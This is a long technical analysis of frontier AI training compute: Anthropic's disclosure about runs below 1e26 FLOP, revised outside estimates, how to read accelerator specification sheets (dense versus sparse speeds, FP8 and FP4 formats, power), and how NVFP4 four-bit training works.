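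The number format is missing too. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on LessWrong, calls the unit "FLOPs of undeterminate nature" in his reply to backslashN. On H100s at 40% utilization for 90 days, a run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 32,500 chips in BF16 or 16,300 in FP8. At the 1.5 kilowatts per H100 that the Mythos calculation implies, those chips would need about 49 or 24 megawatts, respectively. Even 49 megawatts is at most 5% of the capacity that the calculation assumed for Anthropic.

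It is also unclear where one model's training ends and another's begins. A developer can resume pretraining an existing model and release the result under a new name, and the total may or may not include the original run. Kaplan says Anthropic still needs large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. The total includes RL, but the reports don't make clear whether it includes generating synthetic data.

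Outsiders can't check this claim, and Anthropic has an interest in making it because it wants lawmakers to lower their compute thresholds. But IT之家 reports that McCandlish admitted publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. A false statement could also embarrass the company if a regulator or auditor ever saw its records. The claim is probably true as worded, and the main uncertainty is how much the wording covers.

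### Checking the outside estimates

Epoch AI speculatively estimated that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5e26 FLOP, with a range of 5e25 to 2e26. Opus 4 dates from 2025, so the disclosure doesn't cover it, but Nesov thinks Anthropic's statement probably puts its successors, Opus 4.5 to 4.8, below 1e26. If Opus 4 was about the same size, Epoch AI's central estimate was somewhat high but its range was right.

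Kaplan's loss figures provide another check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet both have a loss of 0.279, which suggests that Anthropic built them on the same pretraining run or very similar ones. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6e25 FLOP from benchmarks and that of 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4e25 FLOP from its cost. The two methods gave similar answers for what was probably much the same pretraining, though both estimates have wide errors, so some of the agreement is luck.

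The losses also show why benchmark scores are a poor guide to pretraining compute once a developer uses a lot of RL. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within each company:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
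|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 has the best pretraining of the three but scores 12 points below o3. A method that estimates compute from scores would therefore rank o3 above GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably used much more compute to pretrain GPT-4.5. Epoch AI was right to leave reasoning models out of its benchmark method. But nearly all frontier models now go through heavy RL, so the method is of little use for models released in 2026.

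A model's loss isn't enough to determine how much compute it used, because better algorithms and data lower the loss as well as more compute. Anthropic attributes most of its recent progress to algorithms. Fable 5.2, the strongest model it has released, has a loss of 0.237, compared with 0.250 for Mythos Preview, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that improvement came from extra compute.

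The disclosure neither confirms nor refutes the 1.3e27 estimate for Mythos, because Mythos could be one of the exceptions that "most" allows for. But it undermines the assumption behind the estimate, that a lab with a gigawatt or more will put a large share of it into one model, because some of the models that advanced the frontier used a few percent at most.

### How Nesov revised his figures

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with 3e26 FLOP in FP8. After the disclosure, he revised his estimate to fit a total about a quarter as large. A smaller total could result from less hardware, a shorter run, lower utilization or a wider number format, so he had to decide which of his assumptions were wrong.

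The difficulty is that Nesov's estimate also had to fit Anthropic's prices and its profit margin on serving the model to customers. The cost of serving a token rises with the number of active parameters and falls as the chips run closer to their peak speed. He had assumed that they reach 60–70% of that peak when serving customers. With a quarter of the compute and the same 120 tokens per active parameter, the model would have half as many active parameters, because the best model size grows with the square root of compute. It would then cost half as much to serve, and the margin would be too high unless the serving chips reached only about 30% of their peak.

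Nesov thought it more likely that several of his assumptions were each somewhat wrong. He switched the training format from FP8 to BF16, lowered the serving utilization to about 40%, and halved the number of tokens per active parameter:

| | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Training FLOP | 3e26 | about 7.5e25 |
| Hardware for the run | about 50,000 H100s | about 25,000 H100s |
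| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | about 450 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |

The model and hardware estimates agree both before and after the disclosure. Before it, 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion gives 3.0e26 FLOP, and 50,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 90 days deliver 3.1e26 in FP8. After it, the model formula gives 7.3e25, and 25,000 H100s deliver 7.7e25 in BF16. The raw total falls by a factor of four but the number of H100s falls only by a factor of two, because the change from FP8 to BF16 accounts for the other factor of two. In BF16-equivalent FLOP, the estimate falls from 1.5e26 to about 7.5e25.

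Nesov's revision is a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence for the disclosure, because he chose the new assumptions to match it. Other combinations of assumptions would fit just as well. If Anthropic trained in FP8, a run of 7.5e25 FLOP needs only about 12,000 H100s, and the original hardware estimate was four times too high. The tokens-per-parameter ratio is also uncertain, since it depends on model design and data quality. A forecaster who starts from Opus 4.x should therefore allow for a factor of two uncertainty in the hardware, even if the FLOP total is right.

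Nesov assumes, without deriving it, that Fable 5.0 used 3e26 FLOP in BF16. Fable 5.0 has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, so the two probably share a base model. His figure is about a quarter of the 1.3e27 FP8 estimate for Mythos in raw FLOP, and about half of it in BF16-equivalent FLOP. These ratios match those of his revision for Opus 4.x. His assumption could be too high or too low, since Anthropic hasn't said whether its largest models exceed 1e26 FLOP at all.

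Nesov then estimates how much compute it would take today to match Fable 5.0. He thinks that new training methods, which became available in 2026 after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5.0, make each FLOP about three times as effective. A developer using them would need about 1e26 FLOP to match a model that took 3e26. If he is right, benchmark curves fitted to models from before the change would overstate a new model's compute by a factor of three, which is more than the average error that Epoch AI measured.

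He also suspects Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining existing models between releases. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training and that Opus 5.5 benefited from the new methods. If so, the best ratio of tokens to parameters holds for only one checkpoint in the series, and a forecaster who applies it to a later release will get the wrong model size. Fable 5.2 would also have used at least as much compute as Fable 5.0, even if a fresh run would have needed much less.

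### How many models have passed 1e26

In May 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic knew how small its runs were, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. It counted Grok 3 as the first. "Notable" means highly cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important.

The projection first extends the size of the largest run along the 4.6x trend. It then assumes that other models are spread below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, and that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year. Sampling from that distribution gives the number of models above any threshold. In a conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction but then spend no more, and about 10 models pass 1e26 by 2027. In an aggressive scenario, about 80 do. By the start of 2030, the median projection rises to 235 models,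 with a conservative projection of 61 and an aggressive one of 528.

Epoch AI counts each pretraining run once, however many models a developer builds on it. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3, so the two count as one. If Fable 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 share a pretraining run, they count as one too. On Nesov's reading, Anthropic's 2026 releases might add only two entries above 1e26 FLOP, one for the Mythos and Fable models and perhaps one for Opus 5.5.

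If the largest run had followed the trend to 8e27 FLOP, a 1e26 model would need just over 1% as much compute. Under the projection, 1e26 was therefore a modest size by 2027, but some of Anthropic's leading models didn't reach it. With one of the main developers contributing so few models of that size, Epoch AI's conservative figure of about 10 looks more accurate than 30. This is a low-confidence judgment, because OpenAI, Google and xAI haven't published comparable figures for 2026, and Anthropic believes that it needs less compute than its rivals for the same result. The rivals' runs may be larger, particularly in raw FLOP if they trained in FP8.

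## Reading an accelerator's specifications

Chipmakers report peak throughput in different ways. Some give the speed of a single chip and others that of a 64-chip server or a whole rack, and the largest numbers often apply only to special cases. The table below lists the peak speeds of eight chips in petaFLOP/s (1e15 FLOP/s), each for one chip package doing "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip performs every multiplication.

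Most of Nvidia's figures have to be divided to get the figure for one package. Nvidia lists the H100 by the chip, but it lists the Blackwell generation by the rack. The GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 packages, and the GB300 rack uses the improved Blackwell Ultra package. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia gives figures for both the rack and the single package. Nvidia uses the names GB200 and GB300 for boards that carry two packages, but here each name means one package.

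The figures for Google's TPU v7 come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* gives totals for servers of 64 and 144 Trainium3 chips.

The Trainium2 row comes from comparisons with its successor, Trainium3. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives Trainium3 1.5 times the memory and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of Trainium2. AWS also claims that the 144-chip Trainium3 server has up to 4.4 times the performance of the Trainium2 server, which had 64 chips according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. Dividing the Trainium3 server's 362 petaFLOP/s in FP8 by 4.4 and by 64 gives about 1.3 petaFLOP/s per Trainium2 chip, the speed used in the Mythos calculation.

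AMD launched its current chip, the MI455X, on 23 July 2026. AMD states the chip's FP8 and FP4 speeds. The BF16 speed follows from AMD's claim that the chip is up to 1.26 times as fast as Rubin in that format. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* gives the memory figures. The power figure comes from AlgeriaTech News, a small technology site, and is the least reliable number in the table.

| Chip package | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip power |
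|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | not stated |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | not stated | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | not stated |
| Amazon Trainium2 (derived) | – | 1.3 | – | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s | – |
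| Amazon Trainium3 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | not stated |
| AMD MI455X | 5 (derived) | 20.1 | 40.3 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | over 2 kW (press) |

A dash marks a figure missing from AWS's comparisons of its two chips. Nvidia's FP4 speeds are for NVFP4, while AMD's and Amazon's are for MXFP4, an open industry format that also gives each small block of values a shared scale. Nvidia, Google and AWS don't list whole-rack power in these specification tables, so the per-watt comparison below uses outside estimates.

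### Dies and packages

The H100 has one compute die, while Blackwell and Rubin packages have two. Nesov gives speeds per die, which are 5 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for Blackwell and 17.5 for Rubin. The whole packages have the same speeds in FP8, so it is easy to multiply an unlabeled "17.5" by the wrong chip count and be off by a factor of two.

Google's TPU v7 also consists of two smaller chips in one package. JAX, Google's programming framework, treats each of them as a separate device, so a log of a training run may list twice as many devices as there are TPUs.

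Counting by the die also makes the chips seem to have improved less. A GB200 package is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in BF16, but each of its dies is only about 1.3 times as fast, so most of the gain came from putting two dies in the package.

### Dense and sparse speeds

Nvidia often quotes a second, higher speed for sparse arithmetic. If half of the values in each small group are zero, the chip can skip them, which Nvidia says doubles the standard (dense) speed. In ordinary training few values are exactly zero, so a forecast should use the dense speed.

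It isn't always obvious whether a listed speed is sparse or dense. For the GB200 rack, Nvidia lists FP4 at 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 720 dense, but the only FP8 speed it lists, also 720, is sparse. A reader who compared the two 720s would conclude that FP4 is no faster than FP8, when it is twice as fast.

Nvidia's specifications for the DGX GB300, a version of the GB300 rack, almost certainly mislabel the 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 as "Without sparsity". That would mean 10 petaFLOP/s per package, but Nvidia's comparison of its chip generations gives 5 dense and 10 sparse. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* also implies 5 dense, since it gives the chip's dense NVFP4 speed as 15 petaFLOP/s, three times its FP8 speed.

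Press tables can therefore show a generational gain that doesn't exist. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the B200, a slightly slower version of the Blackwell chip, at 4.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 2.25 in BF16, and Blackwell Ultra at 10 and 5. The B200 figures are dense and the Blackwell Ultra figures are sparse, so both speeds appear to have more than doubled, although neither changed between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra.

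### Training and inference speeds

Nvidia lists two NVFP4 speeds for Rubin, 35 petaFLOP/s (dense) for training and 50 petaFLOP/s (sparse) for inference, or running a finished model. Nvidia says the higher figure depends on "adaptive compression", a hardware feature that reduces the amount of data the chip has to process.

In a July 2026 article on the Rubin architecture, Nvidia describes one use of this feature, in attention. The chip stores the scores that link tokens to each other in a form that keeps at most two of every four values, so later steps need less computation. Nvidia says this is a safe way to speed up attention over long texts.

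It is less clear whether training can use the same method. ServeTheHome reports that at Hot Chips 2026, a chip design conference, Nvidia presented its sparsity and compression features as useful for both training and inference. But Nvidia still rates Rubin at 35 petaFLOP/s for training, and it has little reason to understate its own product's performance. A forecaster who used 50 petaFLOP/s would overstate a run's compute by 43%.

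AMD's marketing supports this reading. AMD claims that the MI455X is up to 1.15 times as fast as Rubin in FP4. Dividing the MI455X's 40.3 petaFLOP/s by 1.15 gives 35, so AMD also treats 35 petaFLOP/s as Rubin's comparable speed. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives Rubin 25 petaFLOP/s without sparsity, apparently by halving the sparse figure of 50. The usual rule of halving sparse figures fails here because Rubin's sparse FP4 speed is only 1.43 times its dense speed.

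### Specifications that change

Chip makers also revise their figures. Nvidia's January and July articles listed up to 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, but its product page from late October lists 19.2 TB/s, which is 13% lower. AMD raised its figure for the MI455X from 19.6 TB/s in an earlier brochure to 23.3 TB/s at launch. The revisions moved the MI455X ahead of Rubin in memory bandwidth.

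The number of times a chip must use each value it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy depends partly on the number format. In FP4, Rubin must use each value about 900 times and the GB200 about 600 times, compared with about 300 for the A100 in BF16.

Trainium3, by contrast, runs FP8 and FP4 at the same peak speed, so four-bit training doesn't raise its peak throughput. The lower precision can still speed up a run by cutting the time spent reading from memory, which peak throughput doesn't measure.

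### How the gain depends on the format

Nvidia describes Rubin as 3.5x faster than Blackwell in NVFP4 training, at 35 petaFLOP/s versus 10. The gain in FP8 is also 3.5x, but the gain in BF16 is much smaller. Nesov reports that Rubin runs FP8 about 4.4 times as fast as BF16, which implies a BF16 speed of about 4 petaFLOP/s and a gain of 1.6x.

Nvidia's product page lists a dense BF16 speed of 4 petaFLOP/s, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives the same number, so Nesov's figure holds. Nvidia's July article can't confirm the figure because it gives no speed for BF16 or FP8.

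The July article suggests why the speedup differs between formats. Rubin has 896 Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, which is 1.4 times Blackwell Ultra's 640. Nvidia also doubled the data each core can process per clock cycle. Together these changes give a 2.8x speedup, and a faster clock could account for the rest of the 3.5x in FP8. The 1.6x in BF16 is about what the extra cores and a faster clock would give without the doubling, so Nvidia probably applied the doubling only to the narrower formats.

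The H100 has 80 billion transistors, Blackwell 208 billion and Rubin 336 billion. All three deliver about 12 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 1e12 FLOP/s) per billion transistors in BF16, so Nvidia's BF16 gains over these generations have come entirely from using more transistors. In FP4, speed per billion transistors rises from 48 teraFLOP/s for the GB200 to 104 for Rubin.

The ratio between formats therefore differs from chip to chip:

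| Chip | FP8 speed ÷ BF16 speed | FP4 speed ÷ FP8 speed | FP4 speed ÷ BF16 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 | no FP4 | no FP4 |
| GB200 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GB300 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Rubin | 4.4 | 2 | 8.75 |
| TPU v7 | 2 | not stated | not stated |
| Trainium3 | 3.75 | 1 | 3.75 |
| MI455X | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The old pattern, in which speed doubles whenever the number of bits halves, holds in full only for the GB200, so the conversion to BF16-equivalent FLOP depends on the chip. A run of 1e27 FLOP in FP4 equals 2.5e26 BF16-equivalent FLOP on the GB200, 1.7e26 on the GB300 and 1.1e26 on Rubin.

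The number format also changes how many FLOP a cluster can deliver. In BF16, 10,000 Rubin packages running for 90 days at 40% utilization would deliver 1.2e26 FLOP, compared with 7.8e25 for the same number of GB200s. In FP4, they would deliver 1.1e27 FLOP, compared with 3.1e26. The FP4 figures assume that utilization stays at 40%, which real runs in that format may not reach.

Chipmakers sometimes compare a new chip's speed in a narrow format with an old chip's speed in a wider one. Nvidia credits Blackwell Ultra with 7.5 times the performance of the H100 by comparing 15 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with 2 in FP8. When both chips use FP8, or both use BF16, the gain is 2.5x. The gain also depends on which older chip is the baseline. Rubin's FP4 gain is 3.5x over the GB200 but 2.3x over the GB300.

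Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, is harder to judge. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists its speed as 12.6 petaFLOP/s in FP4, which is 2.7 times the TPU v7's speed in FP8. If the 8t runs FP4 at twice its FP8 speed, as the GB200 and Rubin do, its FP8 speed is only about 1.4 times the v7's. Its memory bandwidth, about 6.5 TB/s, is lower than the v7's.

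### Speed per watt

A developer with a fixed supply of electricity cares about speed per watt, which depends on whether we count the power drawn by the chips alone or by the whole rack. The 72 packages in a GB200 rack draw up to 86 kilowatts, but Nesov uses 140 kilowatts for the whole rack, which also has to power its CPUs, network switches and other equipment. Dividing by chip power alone would therefore make the GB200 look about 1.6 times as efficient as dividing by rack power. For Rubin, he uses 225 kilowatts per rack.

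The table gives peak speed per watt in dense arithmetic, in teraFLOP/s per watt:

| Chip | Power assumed | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 140 kW per 72 packages (Nesov) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| GB300 | 154 kW per 72 packages (estimated) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Rubin | 225 kW per 72 packages (Nesov) | 1.3 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MI455X | 245 kW per 72 packages (AlgeriaTech News) | 1.5 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
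| TPU v7 | 10 MW per 9,216 chips (xpu.pub) | 2.1 | 4.3 | not stated |

The GB300 estimate is the GB200 rack's power plus the extra 200 watts per package, assuming nothing else changed. For the TPU v7, xpu.pub cites Google's statement that a group of 9,216 chips needs nearly 10 megawatts. It's unclear how much supporting equipment that figure covers, so the chip's lead in BF16 may partly reflect how Google counted power.

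If Nesov's rack figures are right, a developer who replaced GB200 racks with Rubin racks on the same power supply would gain no peak speed in BF16, but would get 2.2 times the peak speed in FP8 or FP4. This gives developers a strong incentive to train in the narrower formats, provided that model quality doesn't suffer.

Nvidia states that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin packages, or 2.5 kilowatts per package. Nesov's rack comes to 3.1 kilowatts per package excluding cooling, so one of the two figures appears to be wrong.

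The difference probably comes from MaxLPS, Nvidia's system for managing power across a site. Nvidia claims MaxLPS lets operators install up to 40% more chips on the same power supply by running them at more efficient settings. Without those extra chips, the site would hold about 28,600 packages at 3.5 kilowatts each, or 252 kilowatts per rack. The rack power is 12% more than Nesov's figure, a reasonable allowance for cooling and other losses. But Nvidia still counts all 40,000 packages at full peak speed in its figure for the site, 1.4e21 FLOP/s in NVFP4 training. It expects only a "minimal impact" on performance, although chips that draw less power will probably not reach that speed all the time.

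Two of AWS's claims about Trainium3 are hard to reconcile. The company says the Trainium3 server has up to 4.4 times the performance of the Trainium2 server and 4 times the performance per watt. If both figures came from the same test, the new server would draw only 1.1 times as much power as the old one, despite having 144 chips instead of 64. Each Trainium3 would then use about half as much power as a Trainium2, which seems unlikely for a chip that is twice as fast and has more memory. The two figures probably come from different tests, so neither can safely be used to estimate the chip's power.

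### The long-run trend

How fast chips have improved depends heavily on whether the comparison keeps the number format fixed. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, peaks at 0.312 petaFLOP/s in BF16, and Rubin reaches 4 in 2026, a 13-fold gain in six years, or about 1.5x a year. If each chip is measured in the narrowest floating-point format it offers for training, the gain is from 0.312 in BF16 to 35 in FP4, or about 2.2x a year. Part of the BF16 gain comes from Rubin having two dies where the A100 has one, and the BF16 gain per die is about 1.4x a year.

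Google's chips show a similar split. From the TPU v5p to the TPU v7, two generations later, peak speed rose 5x in BF16 and 10x in FP8. The v5p runs both formats at the same speed, so a factor of two in the FP8 gain comes from new support for that format.

Power efficiency has improved more slowly than the headline numbers imply. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* reports Google's claim that the TPU v7 is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first cloud TPU, from 2018, or about 1.6x a year over seven years. The TPU v7 is Google's first chip to support FP8, so if Google compared its FP8 speed with the older chip's BF16 speed, half of that ratio comes from the change in format. The gain in BF16 would then be nearer 15x, or 1.5x a year.

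The faster rates are a poor guide to the years after 2027. Nvidia and AMD have moved from quoting peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic to 8-bit and then 4-bit, and none of the chips in the table offers a narrower floating-point format. Unless developers learn to train in 2 or 3 bits, later chips will have to rely on more silicon, faster clocks and better use of FP4. Extending the 2.2x trend assumes that developers will keep finding narrower formats.

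### Rubin and Rubin Ultra in late 2026

Rubin arrived roughly when Nvidia planned. TechSpot had reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected mass production to begin in the second half of 2026. By late October 2026, Nvidia listed the Vera Rubin rack as "Available Now" and described production as "ramping", with server makers shipping systems to AI labs and cloud companies. On 2 November, according to its article list *Rubin GPU*, Nvidia published a guide to preparing data-centre software for the chip "on Day One", so many customers were evidently still getting ready. Runs that finished in 2026 will therefore have used few Rubin chips, if any, and the first large runs on them are likely in 2027.

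Rubin Ultra, the planned successor, is much less certain. Nvidia originally planned a rack called the NVL576, with four dies in each package. The 576 counts dies, so the rack would hold 144 packages. TechSpot gives its speed as 5 exaFLOP/s (5e18 FLOP/s) in FP8 training and 15 exaFLOP/s in FP4 inference. Dividing the FP8 figure by 576 gives 8.7 petaFLOP/s per die, almost the same as Rubin's 8.75. Each package would therefore have been twice as fast as Rubin because it had twice as many dies, not because the dies were faster.

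HWCooling mentions unconfirmed reports that Nvidia cancelled the four-die package because of technical problems. If so, a two-die Rubin Ultra might be little faster per package than Rubin, though it could still have better memory. None of the nine 2026 articles in Nvidia's Rubin list has Rubin Ultra in its title, which fits a product that is still some way off. A forecast for runs in 2027 should use Rubin's speeds and treat any gain from Rubin Ultra as possible only in later years.

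## How a model is trained in four-bit numbers

The newest chips reach their highest speeds in FP4, but a developer can use those speeds only if the model still learns from numbers this coarse. Developers have moved to narrower formats in stages. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s, which have no floating-point format narrower than 16 bits. Researchers proposed FP8 formats for training in 2022, and DeepSeek used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. According to Nvidia's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit*, developers in August 2025 still relied on BF16 or FP8 for pretraining, and four-bit training was at the research stage. Later that year, Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Nvidia explained in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) that this work simulated the format. The software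 rounded each number to NVFP4 and then multiplied in BF16, which tests accuracy but saves no time. Nvidia has since pretrained larger models with real four-bit multiplications, and it believes that the one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is the largest such run to date. Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and saw 20 trillion tokens, so the model formula gives about 6.6e24 FLOP, or about 1/150 of 1e27.

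### The NVFP4 format

An FP4 value has only eight possible magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVFP4 therefore approximates each original number as an FP4 value multiplied by two scales. Each block of 16 neighbouring values shares one scale, stored in FP8. All the values in a tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) share the other, stored in FP32, a 32-bit format.

Converting a tensor to NVFP4, which engineers call quantizing it, takes three steps:

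1. Find the largest magnitude in the tensor and set the tensor scale from it, so that every block scale fits into the range of FP8.
2. For each block, divide its largest magnitude by 6 and store the result in FP8 as the block scale.
3. Divide each value in the block by its scale and round the result to one of the eight magnitudes.

The tensor scale is needed because FP8 can't represent values above 448 or much below 0.002, while gradients in training can be smaller than a trillionth. The drawback is that the chip has to read the whole tensor twice, first to find the largest value and then to convert the tensor.

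The block scales add 8 bits to every 64 bits of data, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per value. A trillion parameters take up 0.56 terabytes in NVFP4, slightly more than the 0.5 terabytes in plain FP4.

### A block worked by hand

Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.90. The scale is 0.90 ÷ 6 = 0.15, so the block can hold 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. A value of 0.30 is exactly 2 × 0.15, and the chip stores it without error. A value of 0.40 is 2.67 × 0.15. The nearest FP4 magnitude is 3, so 0.40 becomes 0.45. (This leaves out the rounding of the scale itself to FP8, which can shift the whole block by up to about 6%.)

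If one value in the same block is 9.0, the scale rises to 1.5, and the smallest magnitude above zero that the block can hold becomes 0.75. The 0.30 is closer to zero than to 0.75, so it rounds to zero. Both 0.40 and 0.90 round to 0.75, and the difference between them is lost. One unusually large value, or outlier, has made the other fifteen less precise. Outliers are common in language models, and much of the work in four-bit training goes into limiting this loss of precision.

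### How MXFP4 differs

MXFP4, the format behind the FP4 speeds that AMD and Amazon quote for their chips, uses the same eight magnitudes but in blocks of 32 values, so an outlier can damage 31 neighbours instead of 15. Its scales must also be powers of two. In the block with a largest value of 0.90, the ideal scale is 0.15, which software usually rounds up to 0.25, the next power of two, because rounding down would push the largest value out of range.

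| Original value | NVFP4, scale 0.15 | MXFP4, scale 0.25 | NVFP4 with a 9.0 in the block, scale 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |

MXFP4 happens to do better on 0.40 here, but it gets the largest value wrong, and that value usually contributes most to the result. In NVFP4 the largest value in every block is encoded as 6, so its only error comes from rounding the scale, and one value in 16 keeps nearly FP8 precision.

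The worst case for MXFP4 is a block whose largest value is just over 3. The ideal scale is just over 0.5 and rounds up to 1. The largest value then becomes 3, so the block never uses 4 or 6, two of the format's eight magnitudes. When Nvidia's researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both formats, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss. If that result holds for larger models, a forecaster should count an MXFP4 operation as worth less than an NVFP4 operation.

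### One training step

Most of a model's arithmetic takes place in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of parameters, or weights. Each layer needs the three matrix multiplications behind the 6 in the model formula. In four-bit training, one step goes as follows:

1. The chip rounds the layer's weights to NVFP4, along with its activations, which are the numbers arriving from the layer before. It multiplies the two and passes the result on in BF16 or FP32.
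2. In the backward pass, each layer receives a gradient for each of its outputs, which measures how much the error would change if that output changed slightly. The chip rounds these gradients to NVFP4 and multiplies them by the NVFP4 weights, which gives the gradients for the layer before.
3. It multiplies the same gradients by the layer's NVFP4 activations, which gives a gradient for every weight.
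4. The chips add up the weight gradients in FP32. The optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into updates, then adjusts a master copy of the weights, also in FP32.

Only the inputs to the three multiplications are in four bits. The chip multiplies FP4 values in groups of 16, applies the scales of both blocks to each group's subtotal, and adds the subtotals in a wider format. The "FP4" in an FP4 FLOP count therefore refers to the width of the inputs, since the count also includes sums that don't fit in four bits.

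The master weights need FP32 because each update is tiny. Suppose a weight of 0.30 is in a block with scale 0.15 and each step raises it by 0.0001. The nearest other values the block can hold are 0.225 and 0.45, so if the weight were stored only in NVFP4, every update would be lost to rounding. BF16 would lose the updates too, since neighbouring BF16 values near 0.30 are about 0.002 apart. In FP32 the updates accumulate. After 750 of them the master weight reaches 0.375, halfway between 0.30 and 0.45, and beyond that point the four-bit copy rounds to 0.45.

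For the same reason, four-bit training does little to shrink the memory a model needs during training. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. If these and the master copy are all stored in FP32, they take 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion total parameters. The NVFP4 copy adds only about half a terabyte.

Nvidia's recipe also leaves several parts of the network in BF16 or FP32. These include the embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers), the normalization steps between layers, and the part of attention that scores how strongly each token relates to the others.

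Nvidia's researchers first tried the simplest version of this method on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, with every linear layer in NVFP4 and every value rounded to the nearest magnitude. Training diverged early, with the loss climbing instead of falling. Their recipe adds several remedies, each for a different fault. They tested these by continuing to train a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 3.4 trillion tokens, removing or reducing one remedy at a time, and the loss got worse in each case.

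### Spreading out outliers

A random Hadamard transform remedies the first fault, the one in the block with the 9.0, by mixing the values in a block before rounding so that no single value is much larger than the rest. A Hadamard matrix contains only +1 and −1, apart from a constant divisor. Multiplying 16 values by it gives 16 new ones, each the sum of all the originals with a different pattern of signs, divided by 4.

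If a block holds one 9.0 and fifteen values of 0.30, rounding it directly to NVFP4 turns all fifteen small values into zero. With the 9.0 in the first position, the standard Hadamard matrix turns the block into one value of 3.375 and fifteen of 2.175. These values are close together, so they fit FP4 well. With a scale of 0.5625, the 3.375 is represented exactly and each 2.175 rounds to 2.25. Reversing the transform gives 9.28 in place of 9.0 and 0.28 in place of each 0.30.

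To multiply matrices A and B during training, the chip multiplies AH by HᵀB, where H is the Hadamard matrix. Because HHᵀ is the identity, the result is AB, apart from rounding, and the chip never has to reverse the transform.

If the signs of sixteen values match one of the patterns in a fixed matrix, the transform adds them all into one large output and creates a new outlier. Nvidia's recipe therefore flips the signs of some rows at random beforehand. This made no difference for the 1.2-billion-parameter model but lowered the loss of the 12-billion-parameter one. Small models also did equally well with any matrix size from 2 × 2 to 128 × 128, but on the larger model a 4 × 4 matrix raised the loss and a 128 × 128 one helped slightly. Nvidia chose 16 × 16 as a compromise between accuracy and computation.

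### Using the same weights in both directions

The forward pass reads the weight matrix by rows, and the backward pass reads it by columns. The blocks of 16 have to run in the direction the matrix is read, so each weight belongs to one block in the forward pass and a different one in the backward pass.

Suppose a weight of 0.30 is in a row block whose largest value is 0.90 and a column block with an outlier of 9.0. It stays 0.30 in the forward pass but rounds to zero in the backward pass. The gradients are then computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction, so the updates are slightly wrong.

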